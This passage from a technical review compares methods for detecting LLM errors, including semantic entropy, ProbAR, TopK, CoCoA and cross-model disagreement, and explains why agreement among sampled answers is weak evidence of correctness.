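| Who sang on "The Great Gig in the Sky"? | Clare Torry | Freddie Mercury | −2.63 | −2.38 |
| What are the top five wine-producing states? | Washington | California | −2.42 | −1.32 |
| Who are you in *Assassin's Creed 4*? | "third-person perspective" | Edward Kenway | −2.67 | −1.68 |

Only the last two scores rose above the threshold of −1.74. In both cases, clipping made the model less consistent on a reasonable answer that had been marked wrong because the reference answer was poor. California produces more wine than any other state, and Edward Kenway is the character the player controls. *INSIDE* counts both cases as successes. The one clear error in the table is Freddie Mercury. Its score stayed below the threshold, and only one of the ten new answers was "claire torry".

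Chen and colleagues support their explanation with four more examples, including two from this table. The two questions with repeated answers averaged 13 and 15 extreme features, while two with varied answers averaged 2 and 3. Four hand-picked questions can't establish a general link. If "extreme" means beyond the clipping limits, the way those limits are set implies that an average token from a model with 4,096 features should have about 16 extreme features, so 13 and 15 would be ordinary.

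Clipping might work simply by making the next-token probabilities flatter, as a higher temperature does. One could test this by raising the temperature without clipping until the answers vary as much as they do with clipping, then comparing the two AUROCs. *INSIDE* varies the temperature in a separate experiment but doesn't make this comparison.

### Disagreement and reliability

The red wings example illustrates a general argument against treating uncertainty scores as measures of reliability. Joseph Hoche, Gianni Franchi and others make this argument in a May 2026 position paper, *Semantic Uncertainty Measures Disagreement, Not Reliability*. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* similarly argues that most current methods measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not whether they are correct, and can therefore create a false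 sense of safety.

Agnimo and colleagues define uncertainty as a property of the model's probability distribution over answers to a question, and every score based on sampled answers estimates some such property. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world. For example, a model trained in 2020 might always name China as the most populous country. That answer was right then, but became wrong when India overtook China in 2023. The model's distribution didn't change, so neither did the score. No function of the distribution alone can therefore always separate right answers from wrong ones.

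This conclusion is sound, but it rules out only a guarantee. A useful correlation is still possible, and AUROC values well above 0.5 in many experiments show that one exists. Farquhar and colleagues claimed only that semantic entropy detects errors that vary from sample to sample. Agnimo and colleagues note that uncertainty estimators weren't specifically designed to detect hallucinations, although people widely use them for that.

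The argument does count against treating agreement as evidence that an answer is well founded. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, describes low semantic entropy as "suggesting factual grounding". Agreement is weaker evidence the more often the model repeats its errors. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are wrong, and its samples all agree for 60% of the wrong answers and 90% of the right ones. Agreement then lowers the chance of an error only from 30% to 22%, while disagreement raises it to 63%.

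Some versions of semantic entropy miss even more errors. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) applies it to single claims by sampling 25 more outputs and using an NLI model to classify each one as supporting, contradicting or neutral to the claim. The score is the entropy of these labels. If all 25 outputs contradict the claim, the entropy is 0, the same as when all 25 support it, so the score can miss the error.

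### Questions with many adequate answers

A model's answers can also differ without any of them being wrong. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, use the question "What is a date?", where "date" could mean a calendar day, a fruit or a romantic meeting. A model that gives all three answers has high semantic entropy. In one of the less obvious cases in AmbigQA, the question is how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction.

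Ilia and Aziz propose a score called ProbAR, the probability that the model gives an adequate response. A second model, which doesn't see the reference answers, judges each of the *N* sampled answers separately:

$$\text{ProbAR}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[y^{(i)} \text{ is adequate for } x\big]$$

The score expresses confidence, so high values are good. With a perfect judge, it would separate cases that semantic entropy can't:

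| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy | ProbAR |
|---|---|---|
| One meaning, right | 0 | 1 |
| One meaning, wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Three meanings, split 4-3-3, all adequate | 1.09 | 1 |
| Three meanings, split 4-3-3, all wrong | 1.09 | 0 |

Ilia and Aziz tested OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters on ambiguous and unambiguous questions about a passage, on the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, and on predicting the next word of a text. ProbAR generally had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy, except with the 13-billion-parameter model on AmbigQA. It also did better on the unambiguous questions, which Ilia and Aziz attribute to its ability to catch confident errors.

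For 50 ambiguous questions about passages, people grouped the answers by meaning, which avoided the NLI model's errors. ProbAR with an automatic judge still predicted wrong answers better than semantic entropy computed from the human groups. This suggests that semantic entropy would have done worse even with a better method of comparing answers, although Ilia and Aziz had used labels from the same 50 questions to choose their judge.

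The version of semantic entropy in this comparison may also have been weak. Ilia and Aziz divided the entropy by log *J*, its maximum for the *J* groups found, because they considered the unadjusted AUROC values misleading. An even split between two meanings then scores 1, the same as ten answers with different meanings, so unlike the usual semantic entropy, this score doesn't reflect the number of meanings.

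### Measuring uncertainty or checking facts

ProbAR can catch consistent errors because its second model judges whether answers are correct as well as comparing them. If a model is asked which team has won the most Stanley Cups, it might answer the Detroit Red Wings ten times. The correct answer is the Montreal Canadiens, so the score depends only on whether the second model can identify the Red Wings as wrong, and the first model's uncertainty doesn't affect it.

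This makes ProbAR partly a fact-checking method, and its accuracy depends on what the judge knows. The judge could look for the answer in the text when the question was about a passage, but for AmbigQA it had to rely on what it had learned in training. The OPT models date from 2022, while Mistral Nemo, the judge for the passage questions, dates from 2024. The results therefore don't show how well the method would work when the judge knows no more than the model it checks. If the judge does know more, it may be simpler to have it answer the question itself.

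A probe trained on answers labeled right or wrong could also catch some consistent errors, but its outside information comes from those labels instead of a second model's knowledge.

### Combining token probabilities with meaning

Token probabilities offer another possible signal when all the answers agree, and they need no outside knowledge. Pawar and colleagues tested several ways to use them. Their *TopK* score looks at the *k* most probable candidates for each token. It adds the average entropy *H* of these candidates over all responses to the variance of the responses' average token log-probabilities:

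$$U_{\text{TopK}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i^{(k)} + \operatorname{Var}_i\big(\bar{\ell}_i\big)$$

*CoCoA*, an earlier method by Vashurin and colleagues, multiplies the token-level uncertainty of one answer by its average dissimilarity to the sampled answers. *Stacked* is a classifier that learns from labelled questions how to weigh semantic and token features. These are the AUROC values for GPT-5.4, with the sequence-probability version of CoCoA and the "Hybrid" version of Stacked:

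| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Von Neumann entropy | TopK | CoCoA | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 | 0.580 | 0.713 |
| AmbigQA | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 | 0.670 | 0.611 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 | 0.694 | 0.516 |
| HotpotQA | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 | 0.681 | 0.710 |
| SQuAD | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 | 0.621 | 0.678 |
| Long answers on regulatory filings | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
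| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 | 0.770 | 0.802 |
| **Average** | **0.550** | **0.647** | **0.695** | **0.677** | **0.679** |

All four alternatives beat semantic entropy on average, but that doesn't mean they detect identical wrong answers. For GPT-5.4, the service returned only one candidate per token, so the entropy term in TopK is zero. Ten identical texts also have the same token probabilities, apart from small numerical differences, so the variance is effectively zero too. TopK would therefore give the electors and the Red Wings the same score. Its advantage with GPT-5.4 must come from answers that the encoder grouped together even though their wording differed.

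CoCoA has the same limitation with any model. If every sampled answer is identical to the one being scored, the dissimilarity is zero, so the product is also zero, no matter how high the token-level uncertainty is.

TopK uses several candidates per token, so it can give different scores to two sets of repeated answers. Among questions whose answers formed one group, the median TopK score was higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of the seven datasets. But between 21% and 56% of the wrong answers, depending on the dataset, scored below the median right answer. An uninformative score would give 50%, so TopK ranged from fairly informative to no help. The electors and Red Wings answers had almost the same perplexity, so a model can be almost equally confident, token by token, in a right answer and a wrong one.

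The *Gated* method uses semantic entropy when the answers form several groups and a classifier trained on token features when they form only one. Its final ranking mixes entropies with probabilities, which have different scales. A 9-to-1 split between two meanings has an entropy of 0.33, so it ranks as less uncertain than a unanimous answer to which the classifier gives a 40% chance of error, even if the split answer is more likely to be wrong. This may be one reason Gated scored only 0.409 on the financial summaries with GPT-5.4.

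Across the 26 combinations of model and dataset, the best version of Stacked led or tied for the lead in 11 and was within 0.05 of the best method in 20. But Stacked needs labelled questions from the same domain, and it can learn patterns that don't generalize. On SQuAD, for example, the strongest feature was usually the length of the response. The datasets were also small, with at most 200 questions each, and on every dataset the leading method's confidence interval overlapped at least one competitor's.

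### Disagreement between models

A second model can also answer the question itself. Pawar and colleagues mention a 2026 method that compares the similarity of answers within one model and across several models. The principle is easiest to see with entropy. If *p<sub>m</sub>* is the distribution of meanings from model *m*, and *p̄* is the average over *M* models, the total entropy splits into two parts:

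$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \text{KL}(p_m \,\Vert\, \bar p)$$

The first part of the score is the average disagreement among each model's own answers. The second part uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and is zero only if all the models have the same distribution. Suppose one model answers "the Detroit Red Wings" ten times and another answers "the Montreal Canadiens" ten times. Each model's answers are all the same, so the first part is 0, but the two models differ, so the second part is 0.69. If both models answer the other question with "the electors" every time, both parts are 0, so the score differs between the two questions.

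The score doesn't show which model is wrong. It is also high when the first model is right and a weaker second model confidently gives a wrong answer. And if both models learned the same false claim, perhaps because their training data overlap, the total entropy is 0 and the error goes undetected. The method therefore works best with models that are about equally capable but make different mistakes.

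Hidden states are poorly suited to comparing two models' answers. Models generally represent text in different ways and often with different numbers of features, so the distance between one model's vector and the other's has no clear meaning. Instead, one of the two models or a third has to read the text of both answers.
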